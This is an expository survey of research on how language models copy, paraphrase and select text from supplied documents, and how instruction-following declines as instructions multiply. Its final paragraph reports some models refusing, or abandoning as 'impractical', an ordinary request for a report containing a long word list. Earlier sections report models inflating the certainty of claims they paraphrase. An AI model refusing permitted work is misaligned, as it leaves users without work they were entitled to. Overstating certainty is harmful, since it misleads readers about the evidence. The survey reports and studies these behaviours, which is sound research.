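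Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found the same contrast with strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. Leading models copied random letters almost perfectly. When the string had long runs of the same letter, or was a single letter repeated throughout, they often wrote far too many letters or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 43 of 250 strings with long runs and 69 of 250 strings of a single letter, but it always returned something for random letters.

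These tests measure copying in a single pass, with little or no chance to plan or check. Wen and colleagues set Gemini's reasoning to low and turned it off for DeepSeek and Qwen. Guo and colleagues used medium reasoning in some runs of Gemini and GPT-5.5, and nothing higher. The models also had no tools, although a model that can run programs could copy a string with one line of code. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can copy when it has a file and a programming tool, and newer models may copy better even without them.

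### Why repetition causes errors

Wen and colleagues distinguish copying by context from copying by position. To copy by context, a model finds the place in the source that matches the last few tokens it has written, and writes whatever came next there. Induction heads do this. To copy by position, the model writes the source's 51st token after its 50th, whatever the tokens are.

Copying by context works well when every short stretch of the source is unique. In 1,000 random letters, the chance that a given four-letter sequence occurs again elsewhere is about 0.2%. Binary digits allow far fewer combinations, so in 1,000 random ones a given ten-digit sequence turns up elsewhere about once on average. If a string repeats one block a hundred times, almost every short sequence in it has about a hundred matches. Suppose the source is 0110111 and the model looks only at the last three digits. After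 011 it finds two matches, one followed by 0 and the other by 1. A longer context would separate them here, but in a highly repetitive string the model can need hundreds of tokens of context. Randomly flipping some digits helps because it creates distinctive sequences that the model can use to find its place in the source.

Copying by position avoids the problem but is hard to learn. Most current models encode position with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which makes the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between the two tokens. When a model copies a string, each token's source is a little over 100 tokens back if the string has 100 tokens, and a little over 2,000 back if it has 2,000, so an attention head that always looks back the same distance would work for only one length. Wen and colleagues prove that a model with a single attention layer and this kind of encoding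 cannot copy all binary strings of up to five digits. Two layers are enough in principle, so the failures of much larger models presumably come from what they learn in training.

The attention weights of a small model trained for the study suggested that it used a mixture of both methods. Some attention went to the markers around the string, which can help a model work out its position, and some went to matching contexts. When the model copied one string wrongly, the last layer attended to the correct tokens but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby.

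Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row number and a column number, as in a table. A line break starts a new row. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, each token's source is in the row above, either in the same column or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. Wen and colleagues trained otherwise identical models of 1.4 billion parameters with each encoding, then trained both further on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The further training used only the strings that consist mostly of one symbol. The table gives the percentage of perfect copies:

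| Strings and encoding | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly one symbol, RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly one symbol, 2D-RoPE | 100 | 100 | 92.0 | 61.8 |
| Repeated doubling, RoPE | 21.6 | 8.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated doubling, 2D-RoPE | 100 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.3 |

The 2D-RoPE model did about as well as the other model on tests of common sense, so the change did not seem to weaken its other abilities. But the copying test suits the method unusually well. A clause quoted from the middle of a paragraph starts in an arbitrary column, so the distance to its source would again vary. A variant of the method learns where rows should begin, which removes the need for line breaks, but it is not clear that this solves the problem of varying distance.

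Stopping at the right point is a separate difficulty. In a string of 300 b's, the next letter to copy is always b, so the only problem is stopping after the 300th. The nearby text looks the same after 50 letters as after 250. Guo and colleagues prove that some models can't solve this problem, however wide they are. The proof covers models whose only information about position is an adjustment to the attention scores that stops changing beyond a certain distance, and it assumes that the computer rounds each sum to limited precision. In such a model, one more identical letter eventually makes no difference to the next-token distribution, so a model that writes the last b correctly will write another, and continue until its context window is full.

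This proof doesn't cover RoPE, but small RoPE models had trouble too. Guo and colleagues trained them on strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, the models copied 97% of random strings, 81% of strings with long runs and 26% of strings of a single letter. The 26% is an average over three training runs with very different results.

Guo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with two layers instead of six, that receives each position in the string as four remainders, after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. The 1,000th letter, for example, has the remainders 0, 6, 10 and 12. No two positions below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 have the same four remainders. The model copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters, including strings of a single letter, and averaged at least 98% accuracy between 2,000 and 5,000 letters. At 5,008 letters, its accuracy on random strings was 0.35%. This sudden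 drop is good evidence that the model was copying by position.

### Contracts, articles and code

Most text that people want copied is much less repetitive than these strings. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, built a test from contracts, scientific articles, program code and made-up security keys. The model has to find a passage in a longer text and reproduce it exactly. For contracts, it must also put the clauses into a structured format called JSON. The table shows the percentage of exact answers:

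| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | 77 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42 | 80 | 91 | 78 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33 | 80 | 66 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Qwen3-8B with CopyGen | 35 | 86 | 97 | 90 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the task | 96 | 94 | 98 | 90 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro copied meaningless keys better than English prose. This fits with the idea that the model copies by context, because a random key has hardly any repeated sequences. It also suggests that many of the errors in prose came from choosing the wrong text rather than miscopying it. The instruction for articles gives the opening words of a passage and the kind of detail wanted, but the model must judge where the passage ends. In one case, Qwen3-8B stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, but the expected answer included the next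 sentence, about control cells. The test counts this as a copying error, though a person might have stopped there too. Training on the contract task raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16% to 96%, so most of its original errors probably involved the required format or the choice of text.

Other errors were clearly failures to copy. In the middle of one key, Qwen3-8B wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" but copied the surrounding characters correctly.

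CopyGen, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds three small trained components to a model without changing the model itself. Whenever at least the last five tokens of the output match a passage in the source, CopyGen can take over:

1. The first component determines whether to start copying.
2. The second proposes a number of source tokens to copy. For articles the median was 197.
3. The third checks the proposed tokens in order and keeps them up to the first one that fails.

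The check uses the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to all possible tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For a source token $x$, the margin is

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(x) - \max_{v \neq x} \text{logit}(v)$$

A positive margin means the model would choose the source token without help. Zhang and colleagues found that margins are usually large in correct copies and close to zero where errors occur. CopyGen therefore adds a learned correction to each margin and accepts the token if the result is above zero. In the key example, the correction raised "IPv" back above "Ipv". Adding a fixed correction of 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average score on contracts, articles and code from 58.0% to only 59.5%, while the learned correction raised it to 72.9%. The fixed correction is less effective because a wrong character and a missed end can have similar margins but need opposite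 corrections.

CopyGen is also about 15 times as fast as normal generation on these tasks, because the model can check a whole stretch of text at once instead of producing it token by token. Its gains do not always carry over to new material. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on articles and code, it did no better on contracts than before.

Results look much worse in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* by Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who gave 11 open-weight models lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and asked for Python code containing all of them. Each model made 100 attempts at each length with each of two prompts. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 attempts were perfect; gpt-oss-120b succeeded every time, while six models never did. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 attempts was perfect, and about half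 contained none of the numbers.

A limit on output length may explain part of this. The best attempt at 300 numbers contained 269 of them, and the best attempt at 500 contained 271. Such similar totals would be unlikely if the model were simply losing its place. Haque and colleagues also suspect a limit, but they had no record of the output lengths to check. The test is therefore better evidence about 100 numbers than about 500. They recommend keeping important data in a separate file that the program reads, and automatically comparing the result with the original. This advice holds whether or not there was a limit, because code with a missing or altered number can run without an error message.

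Editing a long document also requires copying, since the parts that nobody asked to change should stay the same. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) examines the damage that builds up over repeated edits. For two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, deleted text made up 70–73% of the damage. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it made up only 22–27%, and most of the damage was text the model had changed incorrectly. A separate analysis that labeled individual failures found a smaller difference between models, with deletions at 28–43%. These percentages are shares of the damage and don't measure its total amount. Altered text is worse for the user in one respect, because a wrong figure in a paragraph that looks complete is harder to spot than a missing paragraph.

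### Copying nobody asked for

Induction heads respond to matching text even when no one has asked for a copy. Suppose the shop's developer had put a sample answer in the system prompt, beginning "La cliente demande un remboursement" (the customer is asking for a refund). Once the model has written "La cliente demande un" about Marsh, those words match the sample, and induction heads will make "remboursement" more likely to come next. Marsh's letter says she doesn't want her money back, which works against this. A good model will probably get it right, but a sample answer can supply content as well as a format.

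Models also repeat supplied documents. In the experiment with medical questions described earlier, about 5% of the answers copied at least half their tokens from the abstract in the prompt. Those models were small and had no instruction tuning, so the rate may be quite different for current ones. The overruns that Zhang and colleagues observed are a related problem. A model that has correctly quoted one clause of a contract may continue into the next, which could be confidential. Copied text also makes it easier to reconstruct a hidden prompt.

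Some methods for making answers more faithful to a document increase this risk. An earlier paper on the context-influence measure, by Flemings, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Characterizing Context Influence and Hallucination in Summarization*, examines a method that computes the logits twice, with and without the document, and combines them:

$$\text{logit} = \lambda \cdot \text{logit}_{\text{with}} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{logit}_{\text{without}}$$

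Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives normal generation, $\lambda = 0$ removes the document's effect, and values above 1 amplify that effect. Suppose the model is about to name the material of Marsh's desk, and "noyer" (walnut) and "bois" (wood) both have a logit of 3. Without the letter, "bois" would still have 3, but "noyer" would have only 1. At $\lambda = 1.5$, "bois" stays at 3 and "noyer" rises to $1.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 4$, which makes it 2.7 times as likely as "bois". The method favors words specific to the document, which are often the private ones.

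For news summaries by Llama 3 8B, amplifying the article by raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.5 improved a score for agreement with the article from 58.5 to 71.9, but increased the article's influence from 64.6 to 99.0. In the medical experiment, the same kind of amplification made heavy copying several times as common. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduced the article's influence on the news summaries to 16.0, but also reduced the agreement score to 25.5.

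## Paraphrase and selection

Models often reword supplied data and use only part of it. The French answer about the desk rewords a few facts from Marsh's letter and omits the rest. The concept induction heads described earlier may do some of the rewording. Someone who reads only the answer can't see what the model left out, and rewording may slightly change what a fact means.

### Coverage and density

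Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *NEWSROOM*, introduced coverage and density to compare news summaries with their articles. Both depend on shared fragments. A program goes through the summary from the first word, marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the article, and continues after it. With $|f|$ for the number of words in a fragment and $|S|$ for the number in the summary,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f| \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

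A ten-word summary that shares a three-word fragment and a four-word fragment with the article has a coverage of (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the seven shared words were all separate fragments, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would drop to 0.7. A ten-word sentence copied whole has a density of 10 and a twenty-word one has a density of 20, so densities are most comparable between texts of similar length.

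Neither measure takes meaning into account. Here are three sentences that a model might write about Marsh's letter:

| Sentence | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Please send me a new part before the 20th | 0.89 | 3.8 |
| The customer would like a replacement part and no refund | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| I want my money back | 1.00 | 3.4 |

The second sentence is accurate but shares only "the", "a" and "and" with Marsh's letter. The third uses only words from the letter but means the opposite of what she wrote. The French answer's coverage of 0.03 comes entirely from the French verb "a" (has), which happens to match the English article.

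The two measures can also rank systems differently. In *SinBrief* (2026), a paper on summarizing legal documents in Sinhala, systems that select whole sentences had a coverage of 1 and a density of about 8. The paper's proposed system, which builds new sentences out of the source's words, had a coverage of 0.96 but a density of only about 3. Two other systems used more new words, with coverage between 0.86 and 0.91, but copied in longer stretches, with densities of 4.0 and 4.2.

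A third measure is the share of novel n-grams, sequences of $n$ words in the output that do not occur in the source. This share rises quickly with $n$. The first sentence in the table changes only one of Marsh's words, "leg", to "part", but this makes 11% of its single words, 25% of its two-word sequences and 43% of its three-word sequences novel. Light editing can therefore produce a high share of novel three-word sequences.

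### How much models reword

Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, compared model and human summaries of scientific papers that were only about a sentence long. The human ones came from review articles whose authors had added a short note to some of their references. Lyu and Ke gave five open-weight models the abstracts of the same papers, 35,621 in all, along with five examples and the length of the human summary as a guide. The table shows the percentage of words and word sequences that do not occur in the abstract:

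| Writer | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 46.1 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Llama 4 | 39.9 | 81.6 | 92.7 |
| gpt-oss | 39.2 | 80.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3 | 37.7 | 80.7 | 92.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.4 | 77.1 | 90.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5 | 73.8 | 87.9 |

All five models reworded a lot, but less than the researchers did. The researchers may have reworded more partly because they had read the full papers, which would have given them words that are not in the abstracts. Most of the models also wrote far too much. Qwen3 averaged 153 words, and the researchers averaged 25. Length can't explain the whole difference, though, because Gemma 3 averaged 29 words and still reused more of the abstract than the researchers.

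Lyu and Ke turned off reasoning in the models that have it, which may have affected their results. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) found that on two collections of dialogues, reasoning models wrote summaries with more new wording and lower coverage than other models did. Model size also seems to affect copying. In *SCURank* (2026), small models trained on the summaries of large ones copied more from news articles than either the large models or people did.

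The difference between people and models persists in more recent systems. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five collections, including very long texts and European laws in 24 languages. The models used a less varied vocabulary, followed the order of the source more closely and shortened it less. People more readily rearranged the material to suit an argument.

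Earlier models often barely reworded their source text. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2 and GPT-4 summarize the management section of company annual reports, then compared every summary sentence with every sentence of the reports. Between 31% and 42% of the summary sentences were almost word for word from a single source sentence. For example, "we had an accumulated deficit of $112.3 million" became "accumulated deficit was $112.3 million". Another 9% to 15% merged two source sentences.

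### Which facts survive

Even a perfect paraphrase has to omit something if it is shorter than the source. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models for summaries of up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words to find out what the models omit first. The sources were clinical trial abstracts, sections of astrophysics and language technology papers, and meeting transcripts.

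GPT-4o then wrote questions that such summaries typically answer, for example which condition a trial treated. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 10 to 21 questions for each kind of text. A second model answered the questions from the full document and split each answer into single claims, and a third checked which of those claims followed from the summary. A question's score is the share of its claims that follow from the summary. For the question "What was wrong with the desk?", Marsh's letter yields two claims, that one leg is split and that the split runs along the grain. The French answer supports only the first, so it would score 0.5.

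In summaries of clinical trial abstracts, the focus of the study and the condition it treated usually appeared even at 10 words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently, so the models were not simply keeping what abstracts mention most often. At 200 words, the average score was 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for a Llama 3.1 model. The abstracts averaged 290 words, so cutting about a third of the text lost about a fifth or more of the content covered by the questions.

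The models made these choices consistently. Trienes and colleagues measured agreement claim by claim on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical choices. When the same model summarized a document several times, agreement was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Models from the same family did not reliably agree more than models from different companies, which suggests that the order of priorities is much the same across the industry. Newer and larger models tended to agree more with GPT-4o-mini.

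This order matched the views of experts only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.24. Physicians rated statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, but on the same scale they scored only 2.5 in the models' summaries. For astrophysics papers, the study's limitations scored 1.1 in the summaries and 2.3 from the experts, while the broader context scored 4.6 in the summaries and 2.4 from the experts. The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard, since they rated questions rather than writing summaries, and the astrophysicists barely agreed with one another. Asking a model what it considers important is also little help in predicting what it will include. Models rated the limitations of astrophysics papers at 3.6, compared with the 1.1 in their summaries. Someone who needs the limitations or the significance tests in a short summary should probably ask for them explicitly.

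The format of the data also affects selection. The reports that Cao and colleagues used contained about 480 numbers each, most of them in tables. Claude 2.0's summaries included 3.4% of the numbers that appeared only in the text and 0.3% of those only in tables. Tables hold many figures that no summary needs, which probably accounts for some of the difference. About a quarter of the numbers in Claude's summaries were not in the report. Many of these presumably came from rounding or subtraction, which the models often did, so a search for matching digits would miss them.

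### Wording and checking

Rewording makes an answer more useful but harder to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, distinguish five kinds of answer by what they do to the source. The examples in the table show how each might tell the clerk when Marsh wants the leg:

| Kind of answer | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | None | Please send me a new leg before the 20th, when my daughter moves in. |
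| Quoted | Linking words around exact quotations | The customer writes, "Please send me a new leg before the 20th, when my daughter moves in." |
| Paraphrased | New wording, same information | She is asking for a replacement leg to be on its way ahead of the 20th, the day her daughter moves in. |
| Entailed | Omissions and logical steps, but nothing new | She wants it sent by the 19th. |
| Abstractive | Added claims | She wants it sent by the 19th, so express delivery would be safest. |

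Worledge and colleagues produced all five kinds of sourced answer for 480 questions, mostly by having GPT-4 revise the quoted version. They also tested Google Gemini and a system that had GPT-4 write an answer first and then looked for sources to cite. Thirty-one paid annotators rated the answers and were timed as they checked the citations.

Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the extractive to the most abstractive answers, presumably on a rescaled score, since the ratings ran from 1 to 3. The share of sentences fully supported by their citations fell by as much as half between the same two kinds of answer, and checking a sentence took up to three times as long as it did with quotations.

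Comparing these extremes overstates how much longer paraphrase takes to check. The threefold checking time comes from the system that added citations afterwards, which also cited about three sources per sentence, compared with 1.2 for the quoted answers. Abstractive answers also contain unsupported claims by definition. The best estimate for rewording alone comes from comparing quoted answers with paraphrased ones, which took just over 40% longer to check. Readers only have to check that a quotation isn't taken out of context, but with a paraphrase they also have to compare its wording with the source's.

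Whether paraphrase is more useful than quotation depends on the question. One question was whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted answer joined four sentences about the films and their directors, and the paraphrased answer reworded all four. Only the entailed answer began with "No". For questions that combine facts from several sources, paraphrase was no more useful than quotation, and the benefit came from leaving out detail and drawing the conclusion. When users wanted an explanation for a third-grader, the new wording itself helped.

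Rewording can also introduce errors. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted training examples for headline-writing models into four groups by coverage and trained one model on each. The model that copied least had 50% coverage, and annotators judged its headlines faithful to the article 72% of the time. The model that copied most had 87% coverage, and its headlines were judged faithful 89% of the time. A method may therefore make summaries more faithful only by making them copy more. *BLooP* (2026) steers a Llama model toward wording from the source and describes a modest loss of new wording as an acceptable tradeoff for greater faithfulness.

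The trade-off does not always hold, however. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to pick the least copied of the faithful headlines for each article, coverage was 64% and faithfulness 98%. An automatic selector did less well, but still matched the faithfulness of an ordinary model while using considerably more new wording. People also manage to combine faithfulness with new wording. In the comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, annotators rated the human summaries as more faithful and more informative than those of all five models, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence.

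### Lost qualifications

Suppose Marsh had added that the carrier may have dropped the desk. If a model reports that the carrier dropped it, the model gets almost every word right but omits the uncertainty, and the shop may file a claim based on a guess.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often paraphrasing changes the certainty of a claim. They had five models paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings and used a sixth to judge which version expressed more certainty, without telling it which was the original. The certainty changed in 37.5% of the paraphrases by GPT-5.4 nano and 64% of those by Llama 3.3 70B, with the other models in between. When asked to rewrite the findings for *The New York Times*, the models changed the certainty in 44–75% of cases. For single sentences from radiology reports, paraphrasing changed it in 24–38%.

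Some of the reported changes in certainty may not be real, because judgments of certainty vary. The 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs often disagreed, and the judge model matched their consensus only moderately, though better than the average person did. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, which is harder to explain by random errors, since those should go both ways about equally. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on scientific findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of medical findings more often than it raised it.

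Using a larger model did not prevent changes in certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its nano version. When summarizing and paraphrasing whole abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues had not validated that test against human ratings.

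Findings can also lose the limits on whom and what they apply to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for three changes:

- from a statement about a particular group to one about a whole category
- from the past tense to the present
- from a description to a recommendation

One study found that a diabetes drug, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

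When asked simply to summarize 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B introduced a broader claim in 71% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. For full articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as in those by medical experts. The criteria are strict, since changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as a broader claim even when the evidence supports it. But under the same criteria, the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they made broad claims.

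Summaries can also change how a text expresses doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese health videos lost conversational expressions of uncertainty, while formal ones became slightly more common. Conversational hedges also became rarer in text shortened by retrieval, so selection may remove doubt without any rewording.

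Researchers do not know why models do this. Shortening is part of it, but Belem and colleagues still found an effect in texts of matched length. They found no meaningful correlation between whether models agree with a claim and whether they strengthen it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, suggest a different reason. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk" as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than most scientists did. Models might therefore favor such statements when they summarize. This is weak evidence about their writing, because models' ratings often don't match what they write in their summaries.

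Two studies found different effects from instructing models to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Belem and colleagues found that instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced changes in certainty from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The explicit instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common. Naming the property to preserve may work better than a general request for accuracy, but the two studies used different models and measured different errors. The temperature results also differed, with broad claims becoming less common at temperature 0 in the first study and changes in certainty becoming more common in the second.

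Errors can build up when a model rewrites text that a model has already rewritten. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Scientific findings changed mostly in the first round, but radiology reports kept changing in later rounds. In the radiology reports, the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain than the original rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five.

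## How often instructions are ignored as their number grows

In experiments by Belem and colleagues, telling models to preserve the certainty of a claim helped, but the certainty still changed in 40% of the paraphrases. Most people would say the models ignored the instruction in those cases, but "ignored" covers several different failures. In an omission, the output shows no trace of the instruction, as when a model told to include the word "accountability" never mentions the subject. In partial compliance, the output meets some of the requirement, as when a model told to leave out prices keeps them out of the first paragraph but not the second. In a failed attempt, the model tries to meet the requirement but gets it wrong, perhaps by miscounting and writing 54 words when the limit is 50.

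An instruction can influence an answer that breaks it. The 54-word answer might have run to 150 words without the limit. An answer can also comply with an instruction that had no effect on it. The French answer about the desk has 29 words, within the shop's limit of 50, but it might have been that short anyway. Adherence is therefore a poor measure of influence, and researchers measure it mostly because they can check it from the output alone.

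### Who checks the answer

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues published IFEval, a test that uses only instructions a program can check, such as writing more than 300 words or finishing with an exact phrase. It has 541 prompts with one to three instructions each, according to *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), which extends most of the prompts to ten instructions. *LiveBench* (2024) leaves out the types of instruction that nobody would give in practice and applies the remaining 16 of IFEval's 25 types to harder tasks, such as simplifying a newspaper article.

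Programs that check answers also make mistakes. As Kutomanov notes, IFEval's program could miss a required phrase if the model had put it in bold, so its developers added a second, more lenient check. Some newer tests use another language model as the judge instead, because no program can check whether an answer is polite or suitable for a child.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, compared checks by a program with checks by a model judge. They gave each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval between one and ten mutually compatible instructions. With five instructions, 57.4% of the answers met all of them according to the program, but the figure was 81.5% when GPT-4o was the judge. With ten instructions, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. The judge's scores therefore made the decline look much smaller than it was. A model judge's score may be the only one available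 for matters of style, but it is not comparable with a program's score.

### One instruction or all of them

Results also depend on whether researchers count instructions or whole answers. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets instruction $j$, and 0 if it does not. For $m$ answers with $n$ instructions each,

$$\text{per-instruction adherence} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{whole-answer adherence} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

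The product is 1 only if the answer meets every instruction. As with the tokens of a copied text, a model that meets each instruction independently with probability $p$ meets all $n$ with probability $p^n$:

| Probability for each instruction | All of 10 | All of 40 | All of 80 | All of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

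Two models that seem almost equally reliable with one instruction can therefore differ greatly with eighty. Whether the low figures matter depends on the use. A report that includes 76 of 80 required words may be good enough, but if a program rejects any file with a formatting error, the model has to follow all 80 formatting instructions.

The formula is accurate only when $p$ is measured with all the instructions present. In tests by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o followed 94% of instructions when given one at a time. Raising 0.94 to the tenth power predicts that 54% of answers to prompts with ten instructions will follow all ten. Only 21% did, because GPT-4o followed just 85% of instructions when given ten at once, and $0.85^{10}$ is about 0.20. Across six models, predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used success rates for single instructions, and by 2 when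 they used rates measured alongside the other instructions. Adding instructions therefore makes a fully compliant answer less likely both because there are more instructions to follow and because the model is more likely to miss each one.

### When failures are not independent

A model's average success rate on individual instructions doesn't determine how often it follows all of them. Consider a model that follows each of ten instructions in 95% of its answers. If failures are independent, about 60% of answers will follow all ten. That share rises to 95% if all ten failures always occur in the same answers, and falls to 50% if no two ever occur in the same answer.

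*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how often instructions fail together. The test gave 15 models sets of one to twelve rules drawn from 36 types, after a program had removed sets it identified as contradictory. For about 600 pairs of rules, the average correlation between failures was only 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means both rules always fail together. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences also fails to spell out a hidden word with their first letters.

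Averaging over different models can hide this near-independence. With eight rules, the 15 models met 41% of individual rules on average, and 5.7% of answers met all eight. If each rule were met independently 41% of the time, less than 0.1% of answers would meet all eight (0.41^8). The average mixes strong and weak models and easy and hard rules, and the strong models probably account for most of the flawless answers. The formula is safer for one model and a known set of rules.

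Some rules conflict with one another. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) drew up to 20 rules at random from a list of 22 without removing contradictions. In one case, GPT-5-mini had eight rules, including one to write valid JSON, a structured data format. Obeying that rule made it break four others, including ones that required a heading and a line beginning "Summary:", because neither can stand on its own in a JSON file.

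As the number of rules rose from one to twenty, the average share followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. These figures overstate how much the models ignored, because some rules contradict each other. The JSON rule is incompatible with nine others, and about 91% of random sets of 20 contain it and at least seven of those nine. A model that obeys the JSON rule in such a set can follow at most 13 of the 20 rules, or 65%. GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below that limit, so contradictions don't fully explain its result.

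Anand and Chattaraj also found pairs of instructions that are compatible in principle but fail together more often than independence predicts. They report that about 12% of compatible pairs do this, but their confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, so the exact figure is doubtful. In other pairs, one instruction helps the model follow the other. For example, a rule that requires a certain section gives the model a place to put required citations.

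### Hundreds of required words

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) used one simple kind of instruction so that they could give a model hundreds at a time. Their test, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 particular words, such as "accountability" or "strategy", and a program counts those words. They tested 20 models with five random lists at each length, and repeated a request if the model refused or only listed the words.

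The best model included 68% of the words when it had 500. The decline took three shapes:

- Threshold: o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then declined and became less consistent.
- Linear: GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a steady rate.
- Exponential: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout declined sharply with fairly short lists and leveled off at 7–15%.

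Some of the words in that last group might have appeared in a business report anyway, so even 7–15% may overstate how much the list influenced these models.

With short lists, many models left out required words about as often as they used near misses, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With long lists, most errors were omissions. Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every near miss when the list had 500 words. The reports mostly stayed coherent, except those from o3 and o4-mini. With the 500-word list, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

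These results no longer describe the best models. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Three of the original models scored within about 10 percentage points of their earlier results. Newer models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, after a single dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000, while Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half at 5,000.

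The newer models also failed in new ways that kept the user from getting the report, though none of these is an ignored instruction in the ordinary sense. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, apparently because long lists contained combinations of words that triggered a safety filter. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the request was impractical.

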